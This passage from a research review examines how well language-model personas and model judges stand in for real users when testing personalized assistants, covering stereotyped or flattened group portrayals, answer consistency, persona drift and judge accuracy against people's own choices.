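Its comparison of ways to choose attributes is more useful for designing personas. Attributes that correlated with the answers in the survey data worked better than attributes the model rated as important. Human answers to the same question or a similar one therefore help a researcher decide which facts to include in a persona. Designers of benchmarks for personalized assistants seldom have such answers when they write the personas.

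Another explanation is that models have a default answer, and personas only partly move them away from it. Preference training favours one widely liked answer over the full range that people would give. Fröhling and colleagues cite evidence that tuned models do best on tasks where people give similar answers, while base models, which have not been tuned, do best where answers vary.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence. They measured the distances between a model's internal representations of different personas, and found that these distances shrank as they added education, decision style and background to age and gender. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell by 59% in the tuned version, from 14.4 to about 5.9, and by 35% in the base version, from 9.1 to about the same value. Tuning therefore did not leave the detailed personas closer together than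 they were in the base model.

### Outsiders' views of a group

A model given the persona of a group member may also imitate outsiders' ideas about the group instead of what its members think. This is because most online text does not state its author's race, age or disability, and when a text does mention a group, its author may well be an outsider.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this explanation with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and outsiders answered while imitating a member. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions with the identity in their prompts. The researchers used six similarity measures to test whether the models' answers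 were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

For the question of what it is like to have the identity in American society today, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On two questions about political issues, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person and 27 for a person with impaired vision, but only 15 for a White person. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

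Wang and colleagues suggest that White people are misportrayed for a different reason from the other two groups. White Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text about being White comes from others, whereas outsiders often publicly discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

The models' answers were also less varied than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. One real non-binary participant described using two sets of pronouns, and another mentioned misconceptions about who counts as non-binary. The models' simulated non-binary people often gave much the same account of others ignoring their pronouns.

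Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards models for predicting likely text. This can't fully explain it, because a model predicts text best when it gives each answer, including rare ones, the probability with which people write it. Later tuning towards preferred responses is a more plausible cause, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models, which were especially flat. Making the outputs more random did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

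Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought simulated users' answers closer to those of group members, though it worked less well for White identities. It also can't be used for identities that a name does not reveal, such as a disability.

How much misportrayal affects tests of personalization probably depends on what the simulated users do. Wang and colleagues found none when participants rewrote text more positively or judged whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. Choosing between two responses resembles judging a message, so misportrayal may be a small problem there. It could be a much larger one when simulated users have to write messages about their lives, where stereotypes can appear more easily.

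### Three meanings of "minority"

Claims that a simulation represents minorities can refer to three sets of people. A demographic minority is a small group in the population, such as people with impaired vision. A dissenter within a group, such as a young person who dislikes informal language, holds an opinion that is rare among people like them. A badly served user is anyone whose preferences a pooled model usually gets wrong, whatever group they belong to. Of the three, badly served users have the most to gain from personalization.

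A simulation can represent demographic groups correctly on average while losing the other two kinds of minority. In an invented population of 100 users, for example, 80 are under 60 and 20 are older. Some users rate long replies 2 out of 10 and always choose the shorter of two replies. The rest rate long replies 8 out of 10 and always choose the longer. Among the younger users, 60 prefer short replies and 20 prefer long ones. Among the older users, 8 prefer short replies and 12 long ones. A pooled model predicts that everyone will choose the shorter reply, since 68 of the 100 do.

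Two simulators reproduce the average rating of each age group exactly. The averaging simulator gives every user the average rating of their age group, and the user chooses long replies if that rating is above 5. Each time a user makes a choice, the random simulator draws a new rating from the real ratings in that user's age group.

| | Real users | Averaging simulator | Random simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
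| Mean rating, younger users | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean rating, older users | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Variance of ratings | 7.8 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| Share of variance explained by age | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| Younger users who always prefer long replies | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Users for whom the pooled model is usually wrong | 20 younger, 12 older | 20 older | 20 older |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 68% | 80% | 68% |
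| Best accuracy with personalization | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Largest possible gain | 32 points | 20 points | 4 points |

The averaging simulator removes the younger dissenters and makes the older group look uniform, so age seems to determine everyone's preference. Flattening and exaggerated group differences have the same cause here, although Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe them as opposites. Removing the variation within each group reduces the total variance and increases the share that group membership explains.

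The random simulator's errors are harder to notice, because it reproduces both the average and the distribution of answers in each group. About a quarter of the younger users choose the longer reply each time, but which users do so changes. No simulated user has a lasting unusual taste for a personalized method to learn, so the largest possible gain falls from 32 points to 4.

In both simulations, the badly served users are all older. A developer might respond by giving older users long replies and everyone else short ones. Among the real users, this would satisfy the 12 older people who prefer long replies but fail the 8 who prefer short ones, and the 20 younger people who prefer long replies would still get short ones. The share of real users who get the reply they prefer would rise only from 68% to 72%.

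Real simulators may combine both errors to different degrees, and there is some evidence that they lose dissenters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), an early test of personas whose opinion is unusual for their group, reports that models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards typical ones. The effect was strongest for political personas. The paper suggests that models overgeneralize from the demographic description. These personas stated the unusual opinion outright, so a simulated user whose persona does not mention an unusual taste is even less likely to express it. Checks on demographic groups can miss the loss of such users, as they would have in Jia and colleagues' Dutch panel.

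### Choosing personas to match a population

One response to these criticisms is that researchers chose the personas badly and can choose better ones. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, selected personas so that their combined answers would match those of a human population. They had a language model write personas from real people's posts on blogs, Reddit and Twitter, and kept more than 160,000 after quality checks. A language model then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a million people.

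The selection has two steps. Let *xᵢ* be persona *i*'s answers. The first step gives the persona the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

where the numerator estimates how common such answers are among people and the denominator how common they are among the personas. A high weight means that the persona gives answers that are underrepresented in the pool. The researchers keep the 70% of personas with the highest weights. The second step uses a technique called optimal transport to match the remaining personas to human respondents at the lowest total cost, where the cost is the difference between their answers. Personas that are cheaper to match have a higher chance of entering the final set of 5,000.

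On the personality questionnaire, the selected personas had 38% to 50% less distributional error than the best rival collection, depending on the model. On three questionnaires not used in the selection, their average error was 33% lower than the best rival's.

However, most of the improvement on the other questionnaires came from the original pool of personas. Compared with using the whole pool, selecting personas from it reduced the average error by 29% on the questionnaire used for selection, but by only about 5% on the other three. Personas based on real people's posts seem to be a better starting point than many existing collections, but matching a population's personality scores does little to match its answers to other questions. Preferences between chatbot responses have even less in common with a personality test than those other questionnaires do.

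Hu and colleagues also report better "individual-level" consistency, which they measure by comparing correlations between traits in the simulated and human populations. If people who score high on one trait tend to score low on another, the personas should do the same. The selected personas' correlations differed from the human ones by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best rival collection. An error of 0.37 is still large for correlations, which range from −1 to 1. The problem is common, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which cites a finding that neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduces the correlations between answers in a major international values survey.

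Despite its name, this measure does not test individual fidelity, because it never compares a persona's answers with those of the author whose posts the persona summarizes. A persona could misrepresent its author completely without affecting the score. The method does improve distributional fidelity, including, to some extent, how answers to different questions correlate.

A simulated population could support some claims about personalization without having a counterpart for each real user. To estimate a method's average gain, it needs the right proportion of users with each combination of tastes, and the same relationship as in real life between users' past choices and their later preferences. If 20 in 100 simulated users were young people with a lasting preference for long replies, it would not matter which real people they resembled.

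But selection can only change the proportions of simulated users already in the pool. If every persona produces a young user who prefers short replies, or one whose preference changes at random, no set of weights will produce the missing 20. Researchers would first have to check that the pool contains users with such lasting tastes, then select among them using real people's repeated choices between responses instead of personality scores.

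## Repeated-measurement studies of consistency

Users who choose consistently are easier to learn from than users who don't, and a hypothetical example shows by how much. Suppose each user follows one of 20 rules, such as choosing the shorter or more formal response. The rules are unrelated, so any two favour the same response half of the time. A learner sees ten of a user's choices and adopts the rule that fits the most choices, guessing between tied rules.

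| How often the user repeats a choice | How often the user picks the response their rule favours | Learner finds the right rule | Learner predicts the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 89% | 77% | 80% |
| 68% | 80% | 54% | 66% |

The figures assume that a user is equally likely to slip on every pair. Slips mislead the learner and also make the user's next choice harder to predict. Five choices from the perfectly consistent user would reveal the right rule 75% of the time, and ten from the user who is 80% consistent are about as informative.

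This also affects comparisons between methods that learn from a user's past choices and methods that only read the persona. Simulated users lack the tastes that a persona omits, which puts history learners at a disadvantage. Their perfect consistency helps history learners, because noisy choices would make learning harder but wouldn't affect a method that only reads the persona. The two errors may partly cancel, but they aren't necessarily the same size.

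Consistency can mean giving the same answer when someone repeats a question, keeping that answer when the wording changes, or staying in character through a long conversation. A simulated user can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### How often people repeat their choices

There is little direct evidence on how consistently people choose between model responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs in which they had first called one response much better, and 59% for pairs in which they had called one slightly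 better.

With so few judgements, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change, so the last row of the table may exaggerate how inconsistent these people were. PRISM-X provides other evidence, based on how well participants' ratings agreed with their rankings and on preferences measured two years apart.

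People's ratings are plausibly least consistent when they care least about the response. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 25 of these, they judged that the content gave people no basis for a preference. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because neutrality can seem either balanced or evasive.

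These cases don't give an agreement rate, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. But a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests were, also suggests that human inconsistency is more than random error. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a typical persona lacks the information a simulator would need to be as inconsistent as the person it represents.

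People seem to answer more consistently when a question is not about their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

### How often simulated users repeat their answers

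Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report the largest retest of simulated respondents in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They compared 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about workplace change, engagement and their own performance. Each simulated respondent received one employee's profile, with facts such as age, job level and how much change was happening at work, but none of that employee's answers.

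For the retest, they ran 30 profiles up to 20 times on each of 31 models. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between respondents and the second is between repeats for the same respondent. If repeats never change a respondent's score, the ICC is 1. GPT-5.4 tied for the highest at 0.93, and the median was 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded the human reference of 0.78.

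That reference pools published studies of other people, since the Lithuanian employees answered only once. People's moods and circumstances can change between sessions, while nothing changes between two runs of a model. GPT-5.4's figure also rests on just 28 simulated respondents with complete sets of 20 repeats. The repeats make the estimate fairly precise for those profiles, but the profiles all come from one survey. Both figures are for scores that combine several questions, and single answers are less steady. In Ahn and colleagues' panel, 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the item mean was stable.

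A simulator can give stable answers and still have a low ICC, because the ICC also falls when the simulated people barely differ from one another. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.67, but when its simulated employees were asked whether they disliked change, they answered 2 out of 5 in 552 of 560 runs.

Answers to the same question show that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Repeated answers from one persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points, yet the correlation between simulated and real employees' answers averaged 0.05. The models relied heavily on how personally relevant employees had said the changes were, which correlated at −0.72 with the simulated dislike of change, compared with −0.14 among the real employees. A personalized method tested on such users would receive clear, consistent feedback about preferences that the real people do not have.

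Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained classifiers to distinguish simulated from real employees by their answers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, which is 0.5 by chance. The median AUC for the 37 language models was 0.99, and the lowest was 0.97. A simple statistical model fitted to the employees' answers produced respondents that the classifiers could not detect, with an AUC of 0.52. The language models' answers were probably detectable because they avoided the ends of the scale and varied too little from one question to the next. These differences may not all matter for personalization, but they show that the simulated answers are not interchangeable with human ones.

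Models are less consistent when they compare responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judge models reversed about 14% of their verdicts when asked to compare the same responses again, and that one of them reversed 56% of its verdicts on one reasoning question. Overall, the models repeated about 86% of their verdicts, while the people who judged pairs twice repeated 68%. This comparison is rough, because the people and models judged different pairs, and the models were judging quality instead of simulating particular users.

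### Why a higher temperature does not fix this

Raising the temperature makes a simulated user less consistent, but not in the same way that people are inconsistent. If *L* is the log-odds that a model chooses response A at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it chooses A with probability σ(*L*/*T*), so raising *T* moves the probability of every choice toward 50%.

Suppose a woman strongly dislikes jokes and barely cares about bullet points. She repeats 95% of her choices about jokes and 55% of those about bullet points, or 75% on average. A simulated user modelled on her picks her favourite option 97% of the time on both topics, so it repeats 94% of its choices. Doubling the temperature lowers this to about 75% for both. This matches her average, but the simulated user is now too inconsistent about jokes and too consistent about bullet points. A learner tested on it would need more choices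 to discover her strong taste than it would with the real woman, and fewer to discover her weak one.

A real model is more confident in some choices than others, so at any temperature its answers vary more on some pairs. Those pairs depend on the model's training and prompt, and are not necessarily the ones a particular person cares least about.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested five models at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. The setting had no effect on two of the models, so the variation in their results showed how much results vary by chance. For the other three, changing the temperature had no clear effect beyond chance variation on how closely their answers resembled the human data.

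Asking for variation did not work much better. Telling six models to use the whole scale and answer with a real person's natural variability raised the standard deviation across each respondent's answers from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human 1.19. But the correlations between questions matched the human ones slightly less well than before.

### Changing the wording

A simulator can be too consistent when a prompt is repeated, because each repeat samples from the same probabilities, which often strongly favour one answer. It can also be too unstable when the prompt is reworded, because rewording changes those probabilities. Unlike a person, who has tastes whether or not anyone describes them, a persona-prompted simulator has to derive them from the text.

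In the Lithuanian study, translating the questionnaire into English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between repeats in the same language. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.29, although it was one of the most consistent models across repeats. The researchers could not test whether bilingual employees' answers would also have shifted.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of the persona. They told five open models to be a person, to think of a person, or to continue an interview with one. They signalled race and gender with a name such as Ms. Garcia, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", or labelled categories. Combining these gave nine types of prompt, which they tested on self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups and on 100 opinion-poll questions for eight groups.

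Interviews and names produced less stereotyped descriptions and came closer to real groups' opinions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also did better than the much larger Llama 3.3. But the results concern whole groups, so they do not show how often an individual simulated user would reverse a choice. A name also conveys slightly different information from an explicit label, so the prompts were not perfectly equivalent.

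People are sensitive to wording as well. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of harm ratings, each pair given by one annotator to two requests with the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator rated one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another version 0. A simulator that never reacted to the wording of a question would therefore be unrealistic. Sensitivity to the wording of the persona is still a flaw, because a person's tastes don't change when a researcher describes them differently.

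*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wording matters little. The researchers gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, each written in three equivalent ways. The wording explained less than 1% of the variance in symptom scores, while the persona explained about 90%. But personas this different will account for most of the variance in almost any test. For the moderate persona, the average self-reported score was 21.1 out of 36 when the prompt described the symptoms in words and 15.1 when it used numerical ratings. A shift that large could easily hide the difference between two users who both moderately like detailed answers.

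Using one fixed persona template hides the effect of its wording but doesn't remove it. The wording affects all of a simulated user's choices in the same way, so its effect looks like a lasting preference, and a personalized method gets credit for learning it.

### Staying in character

Simulated users can also become inconsistent during long conversations by gradually departing from their personas, which is called persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the persona comes at the start of the prompt and has less influence as the conversation grows.

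Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured drift in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. Three small open models played patients, students and chat partners, and a judge model checked each line against the persona and the speaker's earlier lines. As a chat partner, Llama 8B scored 0.99 for consistency with its earlier lines but only 0.62 for consistency with its persona, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed the drift.

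Some kinds of drift in simulated users would directly distort a test of personalization. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who seem cured after a few turns. They also cite earlier work in which a teaching model could easily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. If simulated users come to like whatever the assistant does, a method can score well without adapting to them.

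Newer models also drift. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their seven models talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. The models' answers to a symptom questionnaire hardly changed between turns 6 and 18, but judge models reading the conversation rated the high-symptom persona 3.5 points lower out of 36. The drop ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. Asking a simulated user about its persona is therefore a poor way to check whether it still acts like that persona. Some of the decline may be realistic, since a real characteristic need not be visible in every part of a conversation (*LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, 2026).

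Training can reduce drift. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded Llama 8B for lines that fit its persona, which raised its persona-consistency score by 21% to 59%, depending on the role. They acknowledge that the reward may also penalize justified changes of mind. The training could therefore replace drift with excessive consistency, which makes simulated users too easy to learn from. Without such training, simulated users may lose their distinctive tastes late in a conversation, when a personalized method has had the most time to learn them. The test would then understate the method's benefit.

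## Simulated judges compared with people's own judgements

A simulated user that only judges responses can't drift out of character over a long conversation. Researchers could check its choice between two responses by asking the person it represents, but they rarely do. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 conference on language processing. More than half used model judges, but only ten tested whether those judges were reliable. Only two included studies with people who used the personalized system.

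Other studies check a model judge against hired annotators, who read someone's profile and guess what that person would like. The annotators' judgements are third-person, because only the person a response was personalized for can give a first-person judgement.

### Predicting choices from a description

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of model judges against people's own answers. They gave four models a description of a real person and asked them to pick which of two options that person had chosen or written. The descriptions were mostly demographic, with personality scores added in one dataset. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

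| Dataset | What the model predicts | GPT-4's accuracy | Accuracy without a description | Cases GPT-4 was highly certain about | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which answer the person wrote | 95% | not tested | 243 of 523 | 94% |
| PRISM | Which response the person rated higher | 73% | 69% | 120 of 991 | about 90% |
| OpinionQA | Which poll answer the person gave | 64% | 58% | 480 of 3,015 | 80% |
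| Empathetic Conversations | Which essay about a news article the person wrote | 59% | 50% | 4 of 506 | 100% |

The 95% on Personal Reddit mostly reflects text matching rather than preference prediction, because the correct answer in that dataset restates something in the description. If the description mentions a love of the outdoors, and one answer praises hiking while the other praises films, the model only has to match the text. The same shortcut probably explains why GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels in the PERSONA benchmark, where it chose between a generic answer and one rewritten to reflect the persona.

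PRISM is the only one of the four datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses. GPT-4 predicted 72.8% of their choices with a description of the person and 68.5% without one. (The paper's caption attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figures with descriptions match GPT-4's.) The description therefore corrected a net 43 predictions in 1,000 pairs. The rest of the accuracy above chance came from recognizing which response people in general would prefer, which a model trained on everyone's pooled choices can also learn.

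P-DPO beat a pooled model on PRISM when GPT-4o judged the responses by role-playing the participants. If GPT-4o relied on the profiles as little as GPT-4 did, P-DPO may have won partly by writing responses that most people would like better.

An accuracy of 73% may still be close to the best possible, because people don't always repeat their own choices. Kirk and colleagues measured how often people did so before comparing simulated rankings with those of PRISM-X participants, but Dong, Hu and Collier did not. Inconsistency wouldn't explain why the description added so little, though, because it limits the accuracy of predictions both with and without a description.

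### Persona sparsity and certainty

The paper's main explanation is persona sparsity, meaning that a description lacks the facts that would predict a particular choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about what they like to drink. A longer description helps only if it includes relevant facts, and its author can't easily know in advance which those will be.

Dong, Hu and Collier therefore asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. On PRISM, GPT-4 was about 90% accurate above the threshold and 70% below it. On OpinionQA, the figures were about 80% and 60%. They recommend keeping only the high-certainty cases when no first-person judgements are available.

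The filter discards most of the data, keeping 12% of the PRISM pairs, 16% of the OpinionQA questions and less than 1% of the essay pairs. The threshold also doesn't transfer between models. Command R+ had high certainty on only 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA questions. GPT-3.5 had high certainty on nearly all of them, but was no more accurate on those than on the rest.

A model can also be certain for reasons unrelated to the person. With only religion left in the PRISM descriptions, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 pairs, compared with 120 before, and was right about 88% of them. In most of these pairs, one response was probably just better. On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better in general, the same change reduced the high-certainty cases from 480 to 10.

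For chatbot responses, the filter seems to select pairs on which most people would agree. These are the least useful pairs for testing personalization, because a pooled model already predicts them well. The filter may also discard many pairs where minority users differ from everyone else. A better filter would keep pairs where adding the description changes the model's prediction, so that researchers could check whether those changes were correct.

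### How well outsiders judge

People who read the same descriptions predicted answers about as accurately as GPT-4. Dong, Hu and Collier hired 30 Americans to predict other people's answers to 300 OpinionQA questions, with three annotators per question. The annotators' majority answers were right 63.3% of the time and individual annotators about 60%, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 on the same questions. On the questions each was most certain about, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and the annotators 71%, but each figure is based on fewer than 50 questions.

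The similar scores suggest that the descriptions limited the model's accuracy more than its ability to interpret them did. Agreement with annotators is also weak evidence that a judge is right about users, because a judge that matched these annotators perfectly would still have been wrong about more than a third of the respondents' answers.

Outsiders also have trouble judging people's emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' reports of their own emotions with what human annotators and language models inferred from their writing. Both the annotators and the models often misread the writers, though the models nearly always did better. Adding the writer's demographics to the prompt improved the models' accuracy only slightly.

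Outsiders do much better when the conversation contains the answer. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) presents 403 scenarios in which an assistant should or should not use something from a user's earlier conversations. In one, a user who once insisted on online-only classes later says a mix of online and in-person would be better. Each scenario has a correct response and one with a planted error, such as following the outdated requirement. On a sample of 100 scenarios, annotators recognized 94.4% of the errors where the assistant neglected relevant information, while the best model judge recognized 63.9%.

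The models often detected a problem but misidentified it. They labelled 26.6% of the responses that neglected a preference as using information that didn't apply. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely helped, so finding that information was not their main difficulty.

Most judges in this test were better at recognizing excessive personalization than neglected preferences. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge also did well on excessive personalization. Its severity ratings agreed closely with those of two annotators who followed the same guidelines (weighted kappa of 0.87). The judge first compared each response with the user's intended request, which the researchers supplied, so it didn't have to infer what the user wanted.

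Model judges can therefore help check whether an assistant broke a clear rule, and annotators are a suitable reference for that task. Neither result shows that a model can predict a particular user's unstated preferences or how much an error would bother that user.

### Three stages of personalization with real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August) compares models with people at three stages of personalization: extracting facts about the user from past conversations, selecting those relevant to a new request, and using them in a response. The dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 real users, most of whom had used a public version of ChatGPT and had their conversations included in WildChat, a research collection.

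For the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B extracted statements such as "user is a Java developer" from real conversations and from three synthetic benchmarks, CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens. Three annotators then judged 1,983 of these statements. They found an additional 22% of the statements from real conversations doubtful or wrong, compared with those from synthetic ones.

More than half of the faulty statements were overgeneralizations, such as that a user was learning French, based on one translation request. Another 16% presented the content of a task as a fact about the user. In one case, the model inferred that someone had five years of experience in marketing because they had asked for a fictional cover letter. Synthetic users rarely pose this problem, because their messages are written to reveal their traits. A benchmark built on them can therefore make learning about users look easier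 than it is.

To correct these errors, Zhang, Liu and August trained a small classifier on the annotations to flag unsupported statements, then had the extraction model revise the flagged ones. In a trial with 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

At the second stage, the annotators and five models decided whether each of nearly 4,000 user attributes should affect the answer to a given request. The annotators marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The published accuracy figures imply that marking every attribute in the test set irrelevant would have matched the annotators' majority about 82% of the time. The best untrained model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the majority 72% of the time. Marking everything irrelevant would be useless for personalization, but the comparison shows how often the models marked attributes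 as relevant when the annotators did not.

The models also agreed with each other more than with people. Their average kappa was 0.60 with one another and 0.30 with the annotators, who averaged 0.43 among themselves. Polling several models would therefore probably repeat the error. Training helped more, raising the share of attributes selected by a small Qwen model that people considered relevant from 27% to 61%. For example, the model initially treated a user's creativity as relevant to an explanation of musical scales, but after training it treated creativity as irrelevant to this factual answer.

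In the final stage, the five models wrote personalized responses using only attributes that most annotators had called relevant. The annotators and the same models then compared each response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalized response. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones.

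| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

All five models overrated the benefit of personalization, but that doesn't necessarily mean they ranked responses badly. Llama gave the highest ratings, yet its ratings correlated best with the annotators'. The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another, so the ratings of another outside annotator like them should correlate at about 0.44 with their average. The best models ranked the responses only a little worse than such an annotator would. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings did no better, with correlations of around 0.3.

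These annotators were third parties at every stage. The users whose conversations supplied the attributes never saw the responses. Annotators might dismiss an adaptation the user would have appreciated, or approve one the user would have found intrusive. The study also combined the annotators' ratings into averages and majority votes, which hides differences in taste. It shows that model judges favour personalization more than third parties do, but not whose judgements are closer to the users' own. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

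### Rewards for visible personalization

Some errors by a judge would merely make a gain look smaller. Suppose a judge identifies the response a user prefers with probability *a*, whichever method wrote it. If a personalized method truly wins a share *w* of comparisons, the share it appears to win is

$$w_{\text{observed}}=aw+(1-a)(1-w)$$

With *a* = 0.73, a true win rate of 70% appears as 59%. A larger test would estimate the 59% more precisely, but a researcher who knew *a* could calculate the true 70% from it.

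The correction fails if the judge's errors favour one method, which can happen when the judge prefers visible personalization. For example, a response might begin by mentioning the user's interest in machine learning, then continue exactly as it would for anyone else. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's traits. The annotators' scores for responses with and without such mentions differed by only 0.03 points.

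Not every model had this bias. GPT-5.4 scored explicit mentions of users' traits 0.07 points lower on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower, a much larger penalty than people gave. Models that mentioned traits more often in their own responses also scored such mentions higher as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models. A developer could get different rankings of two methods from two judges because one method mentions users' traits and the other adapts to them without mentioning them.

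Spohn and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect when they tested a model that only pretended to know the user. A judge that also had no information about the user raised the model's personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. It lowered the model's overall quality score from 8.06 to 6.46, so it was not just rewarding better writing. Giving the judge a profile of the user's attributes reduced the increase in the personalization score to about 13%.

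General quality also affected the scores. A 27-billion-parameter model scored higher for personalization than a 0.8-billion-parameter one, although neither had any information about the user. Randomizing the simulated users' tastes, as the paper's benchmark does, cancels both effects but doesn't help a judge discover what a real person likes.

### Judges tested against users' own satisfaction

Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a user selects, suggests ways to tailor the answer to a question, and writes a report. In tests with synthetic users, a judge model preferred personalized suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a preliminary study, five real users liked both kinds about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. All five did prefer a personalized report to a generic one, so their judgements partly agreed with the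 judge model's.

For the main study, the team interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Participants brought their own papers and questions and explained their reactions as they used the tool. They gave 1,044 judgements, and most of the unfavourable ones fell under the nine kinds of complaint that the earlier tests had missed.

| Output | Common complaints, as a share of complaints about that output |
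|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the user's field (28%); claims that applied to only some of the papers (18%); habits of the whole field presented as personal (13%); false contrasts, such as calling the user one thing and not another when both were true or the reverse was (12%) |
| Suggestions | Too narrow (44%); too far from the question (24%) |
| Report | Too vague (38%); wrong format or style (25%); part of a suggestion ignored (23%) |

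Some rarer complaints depended on things only the user could know. Participants objected to statements that were accurate but that they considered unimportant to their papers, and rejected suggestions because they doubted the tool could carry them out.

The researchers then tested whether model judges could have predicted the complaints. For each kind of complaint, they grouped each output a user disliked with two the same user liked, one chosen to be similar in style. Four judge models saw the same material as the user, along with six examples and a description of the possible problem. No judge did significantly better than always predicting satisfaction, which would be right two thirds of the time. Using fewer examples or a simpler question didn't help.

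The tests were too small to rule out a modest ability to predict complaints. The researchers required at least 50 cases for each kind of complaint, and with 50 cases a judge would need to be right at least 80% of the time to beat the rule convincingly. The rule also cannot find problems, because it never predicts one. Even so, these judges were not accurate enough to replace the interviews. All the participants worked in computer science and used one tool, so judges might do better with other people or tools.

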